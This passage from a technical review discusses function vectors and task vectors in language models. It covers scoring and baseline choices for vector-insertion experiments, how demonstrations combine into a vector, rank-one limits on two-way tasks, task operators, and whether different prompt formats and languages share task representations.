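A model's continuation can pass one marking rule and fail another. The illustrative outputs below are for the earlier example of capitalising "ostrich", with a tokeniser that makes "O" the first token of both "Ostrich" and "OSTRICH".

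| Output | First token correct | Exact whole answer | Answer anywhere in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | yes | yes | yes |
| OSTRICH | yes | no | no |
| the bird Ostrich | no | no | yes |
| ostrich | no | no | no |

Scoring only the first token would let a vector that capitalises whole words pass as a capitalisation vector. Searching the whole output for the answer avoids this error but accepts answers that come after other words. The limit on output length then affects the score, because a model that reaches the right answer in its seventh token fails if the limit is five. With a short limit, a vector can raise the score just by making the model answer sooner. For function-style tasks, the experimenter can usually require an exact match of the whole answer, since the answers are short and known in advance.

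The choice of denominator matters as much. Suppose the model answers 50 of 100 queries correctly from demonstrations. With the vector, it answers 40 correctly, including 30 of those 50.

```
all queries:                  40 / 100 = 40%
only queries it got right:    30 / 50  = 60%
ratio of the two accuracies:  40 / 50  = 80%
```

Todd and colleagues report the second kind of figure, and Da Silva and colleagues report the third. Both are correct, but 60% and 80% here describe the same result. The ratio also hides poor performance, because a model that scores 10% both with demonstrations and with the vector has a ratio of 100%.

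Choosing settings on the test items can bias the result substantially. With 50 test prompts and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. If 20 settings had this true accuracy and independent errors, the best would score about 63% on average. The real bias should be smaller, because all settings share the same prompts and their errors are correlated. But researchers often try many more than 20 settings. Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer, eight numbers of heads and eight scaling factors, which gives 2,048 settings for a full grid on a 32-layer model. They also used 50 test pairs per task for function vectors and reported the maximum. Some of the improvement from 20% to 52% of combinations in their table must therefore be luck, though probably not most of it, and the researchers acknowledge that the 52% is optimistic.

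An average can also hide harm to individual prompts. Nadaf found that the vector almost never lowered a task's mean accuracy below the zero-shot level, but it could still have spoiled many answers that were right without it. If the vector corrects 25 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones, the net gain is only 20. Braun and colleagues found that the effect on single examples was often the opposite of the intended one. Counting corrected and spoiled answers separately takes no extra effort and shows whether the vector applies a rule consistently.

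### Baselines for the insertion test

Comparing results with and without the vector shows that inserting it had an effect, but not that the effect came from a representation of the task. Any large change to a hidden state may stop the model from continuing the text as usual, and this alone could raise accuracy when the prompt names the task or lists the possible answers.

A random vector of equal length measures the effect of disturbance. The researcher draws each of its coordinates from a normal distribution and rescales the result:

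```
r = |v| · g / |g|
```

where g is the random draw. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the cosine between r and v will typically be about 0.016 in size, so r contains almost nothing of v. Several draws are better than one, because a single direction may be unusually harmful or harmless. The control is also rather easy to beat. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction may hardly affect the later layers. A stricter version uses the difference between average states on two unrelated sets of text, rescaled to the length of v.

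The second baseline is the vector for another task, extracted with the same template and number of demonstrations and rescaled the same way. It contains information about examples and answer format, but the wrong rule. The researcher should score each output against both rules. If a plural vector turns "stone" into "stones" and a capitalisation vector turns it into "Stone", each vector carries information about its own task. If both produce "Stone" equally often, the vectors supply something the two tasks share.

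Suppose capitalisation accuracy is 6% with no vector, 8% with a random vector, 30% with the plural vector and 70% with the capitalisation vector. The capitalisation vector gains 64 points over the zero-shot baseline, but the plural vector gains 24, so only 40 points are specific to the capitalisation vector. Reporting all 64 would overstate, by more than half, the evidence that the vector represents the rule.

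The choice of the other task affects this comparison. An antonym vector is a weak control for "first item of a list", because the model may fail by not choosing from the list at all. A "last item" vector is much better, because the two tasks differ only in the position of the item. For capitalisation, a vector for lower-casing or whole-word capitals would be similarly close.

Both baselines need the same search over layers and scaling factors as the vector under test. If the capitalisation vector's score is the best from 100 settings and the random vector is tested at only one, part of the difference between their scores comes from the search.

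## How the examples combine into one vector, and what that vector cannot hold

Most of the vectors so far are averages over many prompts, so they don't show what any single demonstration contributes. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a function vector from each prompt separately. They chose heads by average indirect effect, then summed those heads' outputs at the prompt's last token. They used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

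### What each example contributes

They measured the contributions in three steps:

1. Run a prompt with n examples as usual and record its function vector v.
2. Run the prompt n more times. In run i, block the last token's attention to every example except example i. The resulting vector v_i is the contribution of that example.
3. Find the weights that best rebuild v from the contributions, using the same weights for every prompt in the batch.

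```
v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n
```

An attention head's output is always a weighted sum, so some additivity is built in. But a head computes its weights separately for each prompt, and hiding four of five examples could change how it treats the fifth. One fixed set of weights might therefore not have worked for all prompts.

In the smallest Gemma model, the rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the original ones on every task. Inserting the rebuilt vectors into zero-shot prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the originals gave. In a smaller check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the rebuilt vectors gave between 82% and 112% of the originals' accuracy.

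The individual examples matter less than the close fit suggests. Rebuilding each vector from the examples of a different prompt for the same task still often gave a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.85, so examples of one task contribute much the same thing whatever words they contain. This shared part could be the rule, but it could also include the answer format, which is the same in every prompt. The fit is not automatic, though, since shuffling the coordinates of the contributions and flipping some of their signs brought the similarity close to zero.

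The weights depend on whether the examples can influence one another. Wang and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between examples while letting the last token attend to all of them. Later examples then counted for more. For five country-capital pairs, the weights rose steadily from 0.16 for the first to 0.31 for the last. In the intact model, the second example had the largest weight (0.36) and the last had only 0.18. With ten pairs, the centre of the heads' attention was at position 6.0 when the examples were isolated and 5.4 in the intact model. Equal attention to all ten would put it at 5.5, so the intact model spreads its attention more evenly over a long list of clear examples.

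### Ambiguous and wrong examples

Some examples fit more than one rule. "Jupiter → Jupiter" could illustrate capitalisation or copying, whereas "indigo → Indigo" rules out copying. The following weights are for capitalisation prompts with clear examples in second and fourth place, again in the smallest Gemma model:

| | 1st (ambiguous) | 2nd (clear) | 3rd (ambiguous) | 4th (clear) | 5th (ambiguous) |
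|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples isolated | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Intact model | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.09 |

The clear examples already had larger weights when the examples were isolated, and in the intact model they supplied most of the vector. The heads' attention shifted toward them in a similar way. On a past-tense task where three of the ten examples were clear and the rest were verbs like "let → let", the clear examples' share of attention rose from 32% to 61%.

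An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a search vector at the current token with a "key" at each earlier token. (The search vector is usually called a query, which has nothing to do with the query of a prompt.) The head then moves "value" vectors from the tokens it attends to. Influence between examples could therefore improve the function vector by directing attention to better examples or by improving the values. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the attention and the values either from the intact model (1) or from the run with isolated examples (0), and measured the accuracy F of the resulting vector in all four combinations:

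```
attention effect = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]
value effect     = ½ [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(1,0)]
```

In each bracket, the first number is the attention effect and the second is the value effect. On ambiguous tasks, the attention effect was at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and example order, and the value effect was that large in 56. On ordinary tasks, both effects were below five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Examples therefore help one another mainly by influencing which of them the heads attend to, and this matters less when all the examples are clear.

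On most ambiguous tasks, the preference for clear examples depended on the other demonstrations. When the researchers computed the last token's search vector from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations, attention shifted towards the ambiguous examples. Capitalisation was the exception, since changing the query word weakened the preference more than changing the demonstrations did. This suggests that a function vector from a single capitalisation prompt depends partly on the prompt's query word.

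There is much less evidence on wrong examples. In an exploratory test, Wang and colleagues wrote demonstrations that copied the input, reversed the task or paired inputs with the wrong outputs. They computed the search vector from these prompts and inserted it into a prompt with correct demonstrations. Attention and accuracy often stayed within a few points of normal, so the heads can still attend to useful examples when the search vector comes from demonstrations of another mapping. But the wrong examples never contributed values to the function vector, so the test doesn't show how much weight a wrong example would have. Repeating the decomposition with one wrong pair among four correct ones would measure this directly.

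### The vector as one blended example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the original ones, which is a stronger claim than additivity.

The argument starts with a simplified transformer that has linear attention, meaning that it leaves out the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one. The model has to predict y = Wx for a new input after seeing example pairs, where the matrix W is the task. The best prediction for a single layer is

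```
ŷ = W′ x_query,   W′ ∝ Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ
```

so each example's output counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. The paper then adds an empty token between each input and output to stand for the arrow. It finds possible solutions in which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at each arrow:

```
x̄ = Σ_i β_i x_i,   ȳ = Σ_i β_i y_i
```

After a researcher moves this vector to a zero-shot prompt, the model has one example, the pair (x̄, ȳ), and the estimate becomes

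```
W′ ∝ ȳ x̄ᵀ
```

This matrix has rank one, which means that its output is a multiple of ȳ for every input.

Switching the case of a letter in both directions (a → A, B → b) shows why this is a limit. Ignore which letter it is, and write lower case as (1, 0) and upper case as (0, 1). Two separate examples, one in each direction, give the correct matrix:

```
W′ = (0,1)ᵀ(1,0) + (1,0)ᵀ(0,1) = [0 1]
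                                 [1 0]
```

Now blend them, with weight p on the lower-to-upper example and q on the other:

```
x̄ = (p, q),   ȳ = (q, p)
output for a lower-case letter:   p · (q, p)
output for an upper-case letter:  q · (q, p)
```

If p and q are both positive, the two outputs point in the same direction. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the model would answer in upper case every time and get half of the letters right. More generally, a rank-one matrix can send x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. All its outputs, including x and y, are multiples of one vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice to x gives c²x, which equals x only if c² = 1.

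The paper tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations, using tasks in one direction, the other direction, and both mixed. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with demonstrations and with the vector.

| Task | One direction | Other direction | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
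| Singular and plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| Present and past tense | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |

Letter case gives the clearest result. The model did the mixed task perfectly from demonstrations, but with the vector it usually produced the right letter in upper or lower case more or less at random. The results for past tenses and French are less informative, because the model was right only about half the time even with demonstrations. Two other tasks that work in both directions, copying a letter (98% with the vector) and antonyms (73%), were exceptions. The paper treats these as the cases y = x and y = −x, though a word's antonym is its negative only in an idealised sense.

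The result fits the prediction, but the rank-one explanation is less certain. Taken literally, it would also rule out capitalisation, because a rank-one matrix maps every input to a multiple of the same vector and so can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B". Yet the vector capitalised letters 91% of the time. In a real model, later layers presumably supply the letter, so the limit can apply only to what the vector adds, such as the choice of case.

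The proof also requires exact outputs, whereas a language model only needs to give the right token the highest score. If the weights in the example above had opposite signs, such as p = 1 and q = −1, the outputs would be (−1, 1) for lower-case inputs and (1, −1) for upper-case ones, so the correct case would score higher each time. The limit therefore holds only if the examples' weights have the same sign.

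Another, simpler explanation for the failure is that, with demonstrations in the prompt, the model could switch case by finding an example whose input has the same case as the query and following it. When it instead receives a vector taken from a prompt with a different query, it has no examples to compare with the new query. On this view, antonyms work because the model already has a procedure that finds opposites in both directions, and the vector only has to trigger it. A useful test would be a two-way task that the model can perform from an instruction alone but whose pairs are not opposites. The vector would fail on this task under the rank-one account but could work under the trigger account.

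### Recording a change to every head

Some tasks go in only one direction but still seem to need more than a vector. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, studied two such tasks, reversing a sequence of letters and removing its duplicates. They recorded how demonstrations change the output of every attention head, rather than extracting a vector.

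A head's output u is a sum of value vectors v_i weighted by attention α_i, which adds up to one. The sum splits into a part from the demonstrations and a part from all other tokens:

```
u = Σ_(i in other tokens) α_i v_i + Σ_(i in demonstrations) α_i v_i
  = w u′ + b
```

Here w is the share of attention on tokens outside the demonstrations, and b is the contribution from the demonstrations. The vector u′ is what the head would output if the demonstrations were hidden and its attention to the other tokens were scaled up to sum to one. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the demonstrations, its output is 0.2u′ + b.

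This equation is exact for any single prompt. A task operator consists of the w and b values for every head in every layer, averaged over 32 prompts. It has separate values for the template tokens (such as "Input:" and "Output:"), the query tokens and the tokens the model generates. To use the operator, the researchers run a zero-shot prompt and replace each head's output u′ with wu′ + b.

Averaging makes the method approximate, but the values are fairly stable. On three of the tasks, w typically varied by less than 10% between prompts at 81% of the sites tested, where a site is one head at one token in one layer. The b vectors had a mean cosine similarity above 0.9 at 92% of sites.

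A fixed vector adds the same thing to every input, whereas an operator's effect depends on u′ and therefore on the input. An operator also contains far more information, with about 132,000 numbers per template position in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4,096 in a single vector.

The following results are percentage accuracies for instruction-tuned models on sequences of 5 to 12 letters. All methods used eight demonstrations, and zero-shot accuracy was 0% in every case.

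| Model | Task | Few-shot | State replacement | Function vector | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Upper case | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reverse | 67 | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | Remove duplicates | 77 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Upper case | 100 | 88 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reverse | 48 | 6 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Remove duplicates | 38 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

The operator came much closer than the function vector to few-shot accuracy on reversal, and on removing duplicates in Llama. But the function vector reached 57% on removing duplicates in Qwen3-8B, so a single vector does not always fail on tasks of this kind.

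Much of the operator's advantage comes from acting at more positions. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the full operator reversed 39% of sequences. When Xiong and colleagues applied it only at the template tokens, accuracy fell to 8%. Adding the query's tokens raised it to 18%, and adding the generated tokens instead gave 9%. A model reversing a sequence must pick a different letter at each step, so information at the last prompt token alone may not be enough.

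It is harder to tell how much the scaling by w contributes. With only the scaling or only the added vectors at the template tokens, accuracy was zero on all the translation, plural and letter tasks. Yet an added vector alone can be enough for a task, since an ordinary function vector reached 95% on upper case in the same model. The added vectors may have failed here because adding them in every layer without reducing u′ pushes the hidden states too far from their normal values.

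Xiong and colleagues argue that the operator reproduces few-shot behaviour, including its failures. On difficult science questions, where demonstrations barely helped the two Llama models or made them worse, the operator brought no improvement either. They note that averaging over more prompts lowered the operator's accuracy on reversal in Llama-3.1-8B from 56% to 52%, closer to the few-shot figure of 48%. The drop is six of the 128 test sequences, and similar accuracy does not show that the operator and the demonstrations give the same answers. The match also depends on the template. When the prompts used a plain arrow, Qwen3-8B removed duplicates correctly 35% of the time with demonstrations, but only 8% with the operator.

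More demonstrations take up more of each head's attention, so w approaches zero and the operator becomes unreliable. Xiong and colleagues avoided this by extracting operators from batches of eight examples and averaging them. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at removing duplicates rose from 28% with eight examples to 46% with 64. Averaging can therefore combine information from separate sets of examples, even on a task where a single vector does badly.

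### Small transformers trained on known tasks

Nobody knows which tasks a pretrained model was trained on or which procedure it uses for them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. Their main task was linear regression. Each prompt had its own hidden weights w, and the model had to predict w · x given examples.

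They tested for a task vector by patching the hidden state at the output of an example into a placeholder at the start of a zero-shot prompt, at the same layer, and measuring the prediction error. In a three-layer model, the error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for a guess without any information about the task. The state after the second layer worked best. So a task vector can form without any training on language, as in Han and colleagues' regression model.

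However, the researchers found no task vector when the prompts had an extra token between input and output, like the arrow in "cat → Cat". This seems to conflict with the analysis of linear attention, where the blended example appears at such a token. The two results may not contradict each other, because the models differ in several ways, including how they handle attention and position. But a theory about one kind of small model evidently does not apply to all small models.

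The vector became less distinct as the models got deeper. In a model with eight layers, patching did little better than a guess, although the model still solved the task from demonstrations. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a deeper model may compute the answer directly from the examples instead of storing an estimate of w first, or that the information may be spread over several layers. Patching one layer at a time can't distinguish these explanations, but patching several layers together might.

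The researchers then trained eight-layer models to also answer zero-shot prompts with a task vector inserted at a chosen layer. If this layer was in the middle or later, accuracy with the vector came close to few-shot accuracy, and few-shot accuracy stayed about the same. A model can therefore be good at few-shot prompts with or without a usable task vector. The vector had some benefits on unfamiliar prompts. For instance, models trained to form one adapted better when the rule changed partway through a list of examples.

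### What carries over to pretrained models

Wang and colleagues did their decomposition in pretrained models, so their evidence that contributions add up does not depend on an analogy with small models. But capitalisation was the only string task among their ten, and none involved selecting from a list or reporting a length. It is an open question whether contributions also add up when the answer depends on an item's position.

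The evidence for the blended-example account is more mixed. Two findings support the idea that the vector is a weighted mixture of the examples. In a pretrained model, the final arrow gathers information from the examples' outputs just before the layer where the vector works best. Changing a later example also alters the vector more than changing an earlier one, as the theory predicts for a model that can only attend backwards.

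They don't show that the model uses the mixture as one example. In trained linear transformers, the vector performed about as well as a single demonstration. In Llama-13B, it often did better:

| Type of task | One demonstration | Vector, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 70 | 69 |
| Letters and lists | 74 | 86 |
| Translation | 58 | 74 |
| Grammar | 56 | 85 |
| Two-way tasks | 45 | 51 |

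The figures don't refute the account, because a blend of ten examples might be more useful than any one of them. But they do show that the accuracy of one ordinary demonstration is not a ceiling. The paper also reports results for inserting a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, which should relax the rank-one limit. On two-way tasks, this was only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points better than using a single vector.

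The effect of depth in small models does not carry over simply to pretrained ones. GPT-J and the largest Llama 2 are far deeper than the small models, yet both have vectors that work on many tasks. Reversal in Qwen3-8B is closer to what happens in the eight-layer transformer, because the model succeeds from demonstrations while single vectors mostly fail. The operator's 60% on reversal suggests that much of the information missing from single vectors is spread over layers and positions. No one has shown that a pretrained model performs such a task without any stable representation of the rule.

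## Whether different prompts for one task give the same representation

A prompt can convey the capitalisation rule through examples such as "cat → Cat", the instruction "Write the word with a capital letter", or multiple-choice questions in which the capitalised word is always the right option. By the criterion of invariance, a vector that represents the rule itself should be the same in all these cases. To test this, researchers convey the same rule in different ways and compare the resulting vectors, the attention heads that produce them, and the vectors' effects in new prompts.

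These comparisons can give different results. A head may write different vectors for different prompts, and vectors from separate heads may be similar. Dissimilar vectors can also lead to the same answer, as with Nadaf's templates, where cosine similarity hardly predicted whether a vector would transfer.

### Demonstrations and written instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to instructions. They used 50 tasks, including capitalisation, list selection and word length, and concentrated on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure has four steps:

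1. Show a much larger model some solved examples of a task and have it write instructions, such as "Create an opposing term" for antonyms. Keep the five that work best for the model under study.
2. Put these instructions before various queries and average each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Replace the instruction with text that does not describe the task, and measure each head's indirect effect on these prompts.
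4. Build the vectors from the top 20 heads in the usual way.

An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so step 3 needs a new baseline. Davidson and colleagues used three: random tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Only the last still gives the model a task. The final ranking averages over all three baselines.

Instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves produced much higher accuracy, averaging 83% and 85% in the two instruction-tuned models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, instruction vectors had little effect when inserted a third of the way through the model. They worked best at layer 15 of 32, compared with layer 8 for vectors from demonstrations.

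The two kinds of prompt led to mostly different heads. The top 20 heads for each kind had 7 in common in each of the two 3B models, and 4 in common in each of the two 8B models. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

The true overlap may be larger, because the two rankings use different baselines. The demonstration ranking uses shuffled labels, which break the correct pairing but still show the answer format, so a head that supplies the format scores low. The instruction ranking uses random tokens, which remove the format as well, so the same head could score high. Patching both kinds of average into the same bare prompts would make the rankings comparable. The selection method also affects which heads are found, since Pham and colleagues' relevance scores picked mostly different heads than causal mediation did.

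Davidson and colleagues also measured how much each set of heads contributes with the other kind of prompt. The table gives the average effect per head on the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, as a range across the four models.

| Heads chosen with | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Instructions | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

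The heads chosen with demonstrations have large effects with demonstrations and small ones with instructions. In the two base models, the heads chosen with instructions have about the same modest effect with either kind of prompt. However, the results for both sets presumably include the few heads they share, which could account for much of each set's effect with the other kind of prompt.

The researchers got similar results when they built vectors from the heads for one kind of prompt and the average outputs for the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations. Vectors built from the least important heads gave no better accuracy than using no vector, so the mixed vectors did carry information about the task.

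If the two vectors contain different information, adding both should help more than adding either one. It did in three of the four models, again except the base 8B model. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger. When the researchers added the same vector twice as a control, accuracy in some models was about as high as with two different vectors. The control did less well when they chose the best layers, so combining different vectors probably has some benefit beyond the added strength, though these experiments do not show how much.

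Instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models also worked in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy was close to that in the tuned models and clearly higher than with the base models' own instruction vectors. The later layers of these base models can therefore use such a vector, even though the models' own attention heads produce a less effective one from an instruction. The two Llama-3.2 base models gained little or nothing from the tuned models' vectors.

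All these results are averages over tasks, so they do not show whether the instruction "Write the word with a capital letter" and the example "cat → Cat" share more heads than, say, two ways of asking for the middle item of a list.

### Other languages and multiple choice

*Causality ≠ Invariance* uses only demonstrations, but varies their language and answer format. It covers seven relations between words: antonyms, synonyms, translations, past tenses, plurals, categories (apple → fruit) and effects (rain → wet). Each relation appears in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English with a letter as the answer. There are 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. The models are Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

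The paper ranks heads in two ways. One is the average indirect effect, measured over all three formats, which leads to function vectors. The other is representational similarity analysis, which finds heads that respond alike to the same relation in any format. For each head, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then correlate these similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair:

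```
score of head = rank correlation between cos(a(p), a(q)) and same(p, q), over all pairs p, q
```

where a(p) is the head's output at the last token of prompt p. The following example has four prompts and two heads, with illustrative similarities.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plural, open-ended and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
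| Antonym and plural, both open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym and plural, both multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Open-ended antonym, multiple-choice plural | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Multiple-choice antonym, open-ended plural | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Head A groups the prompts by relation and scores 0.83, while Head B groups them by format and scores 0. The paper calls the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

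In all four models, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and between zero and four in their top 20. Their top 100 overlapped more than expected by chance, with 28 shared heads in the smaller Llama model and 6 in the larger one.

### How far function vectors depend on the format

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, function vectors grouped by prompt format. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations, while vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but the method nearly guarantees this because it selects attention heads for that property.

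The function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts required the word itself, so answering with a letter does not explain the difference between formats. Using different heads does not fully explain it either. Three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and their outputs for one relation were also nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

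The paper concludes that no simple linear comparison can recover a common representation of the relation from these heads. But the two cosine similarities do not quite support this. Suppose that each vector, scaled to length one, is the sum of a format part f and a relation part c, all at right angles to one another, and that the relation part is identical in both formats:

```
v = f + c,   |f|² = 0.9,   |c|² = 0.1

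same format, different relation:  cos = |f|² = 0.9
different format, same relation:  cos = |c|² = 0.1
```

In this example, the model represents the relation the same way in every format, yet the vectors for one relation in different formats are nearly at right angles because the format part is much larger than the relation part. Subtracting each format's average over all relations before comparing the vectors would show whether the real vectors also share a relation part that the format part hides.

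A patching experiment in the same paper gives some reason to think that different prompts for one task give the same representation. The researchers took head outputs from correct prompts in one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. The most effective single head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points when patched from multiple-choice to open-ended English prompts, and by 41 points from French to English. The heads that worked were mostly function-vector heads, and none were among the top five concept heads. Patching into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect (1 to 2 points). So a function-vector head can carry usable information about the relation from one format to another, at least when the model answers with a word.

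### Stronger or more consistent

The steering tests used ambiguous prompts. Each had three examples of one relation, followed by two of English-to-French translation and a query. Without an added vector, the model tends to translate the query. The researchers added a vector for the other relation and measured how much the probability of that relation's answer changed.

One example tests vectors for antonyms on the query "salty" in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Without a vector, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

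| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet +56 | sweet +49 |
| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27 | sweet +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | sweet +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the bracket. So the function vector carried the language and answer format of its source as well as the relation. Across all the relations, function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but these effects often disappeared when the formats differed, especially with multiple choice. The effects of concept vectors varied less between formats.

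Concept vectors can also work in a language other than the one they came from. In a version of the test with Spanish words, a concept vector from English antonyms made the model favour the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector presumably strengthened the antonym relation while the prompt determined the language.

The contrast with function vectors may partly reflect the strength of the intervention. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which amplifies the format part too. Patching a head's output at its normal size had worked across formats.

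A more serious weakness of concept vectors is that they did almost nothing in zero-shot prompts. Patching the concept heads into corrupted prompts did not restore the task either. Concept vectors helped only when the prompt already contained examples of the relation. They meet the invariance criterion much better than function vectors do, but they don't meet the causal standard of making a model perform a task from a prompt without demonstrations. The paper suggests that the concept heads may detect a relation that the function-vector heads then use, or that they may belong to a backup mechanism, but it tests neither explanation.

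### Heads whose outputs name the task

A third way to look for a common representation is to decode each head's output into words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with the logit lens on 17 tasks, mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Some heads produced words that describe the task. One head in layer 16 gave "cities" both for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries with their capitals. For products and their makers, it gave "companies".

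They call a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens is on a list of words for the task. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. This is much higher than the 20 to 35% that Davidson and colleagues found in similar models, but the two figures measure different things. Lexical task heads are specific to one task and only have to pass a lenient threshold, whereas the function-vector heads are a fixed number of heads with the largest average effects across all tasks.

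A head can qualify without representing the rule. In an instruction prompt, it could copy "city" from the instruction, and in an example prompt, it could respond to the fact that London and Seoul are cities. Many of the listed words name the type of answer (country, company, French) and would fit several rules. "Cities", for example, fits both a country's capital and its largest city. The words for antonyms, such as "opposite" and "reverse", are better evidence because they describe the relation between input and output. Comparing countries' capitals with their largest cities would test whether any of the heads distinguish two rules with the same type of answer.

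The heads do affect the model's answers. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, scaled them up and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or examples, but not when they came from a related task such as naming the currency. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. So on some tasks, most of the information the model needs must reach the answer by another path.

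Function vectors seem to be part of that path. The paper describes the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads as largely disjoint, but doesn't give a number for the overlap. As with the 73%, this compares heads chosen for one task with heads chosen by an average over tasks, so ranking the function-vector heads separately for each task might show more overlap.

### Why some prompts fail

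The same heads partly explain why a model can do a task with one prompt but not with another. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the model sometimes named the film it appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of the maker, Dodge. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads and produced larger outputs from them. Adding examples had the same effect, and the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks.

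To test for cause and effect, Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over successful prompts, scaled up the averages and patched them into prompts that had failed. This corrected some of the answers and made other heads, whose decoded outputs contain the answer itself, favour the right answer more strongly. However, the researchers had selected these prompts because the model got them wrong, so accuracy could only rise, and any disturbance might correct a few answers. Patching in heads from another task would measure how many answers a disturbance alone corrects.

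Sometimes a prompt fails because an example fits a second rule. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model gave "America" for the Bluesmobile. The second example could show a product's maker or its country. Prompts with such an ambiguous example activated the "company" heads less and the "country" heads more than prompts with clear examples did. This is a correlation, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector depends mostly on the clear examples in a prompt.

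None of the 17 tasks involves capitalising a word, selecting from a list or reporting a length. "Uppercase" and "length" would be obvious words to look for, but it is harder to list words that would identify the rule "second letter of the word" and not just show that the answer is a letter.

### A translation vector and other languages

Changing the target language of a translation task changes the rule itself, so it tests how specific a vector is. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya from English words translated into French, German or Spanish. They inserted each vector into zero-shot prompts with 120 other English words and recorded the rank of the correct translation in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

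The correct word moved up the ranking in all ten languages, and it rose most when the researchers inserted the vector in the middle layers. For "password" in Gemma, the tokens that gained most were Italian, French, Spanish and Russian. The vectors for all the translation directions also came from largely the same heads, sharing 8 of the top ten in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya.

They also removed the vector's direction from the hidden state:

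```
h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂
```

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one. Translations then ranked lower, including those into languages that had not supplied the vector, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two percentage points. The direction therefore seems to matter for translation in particular.

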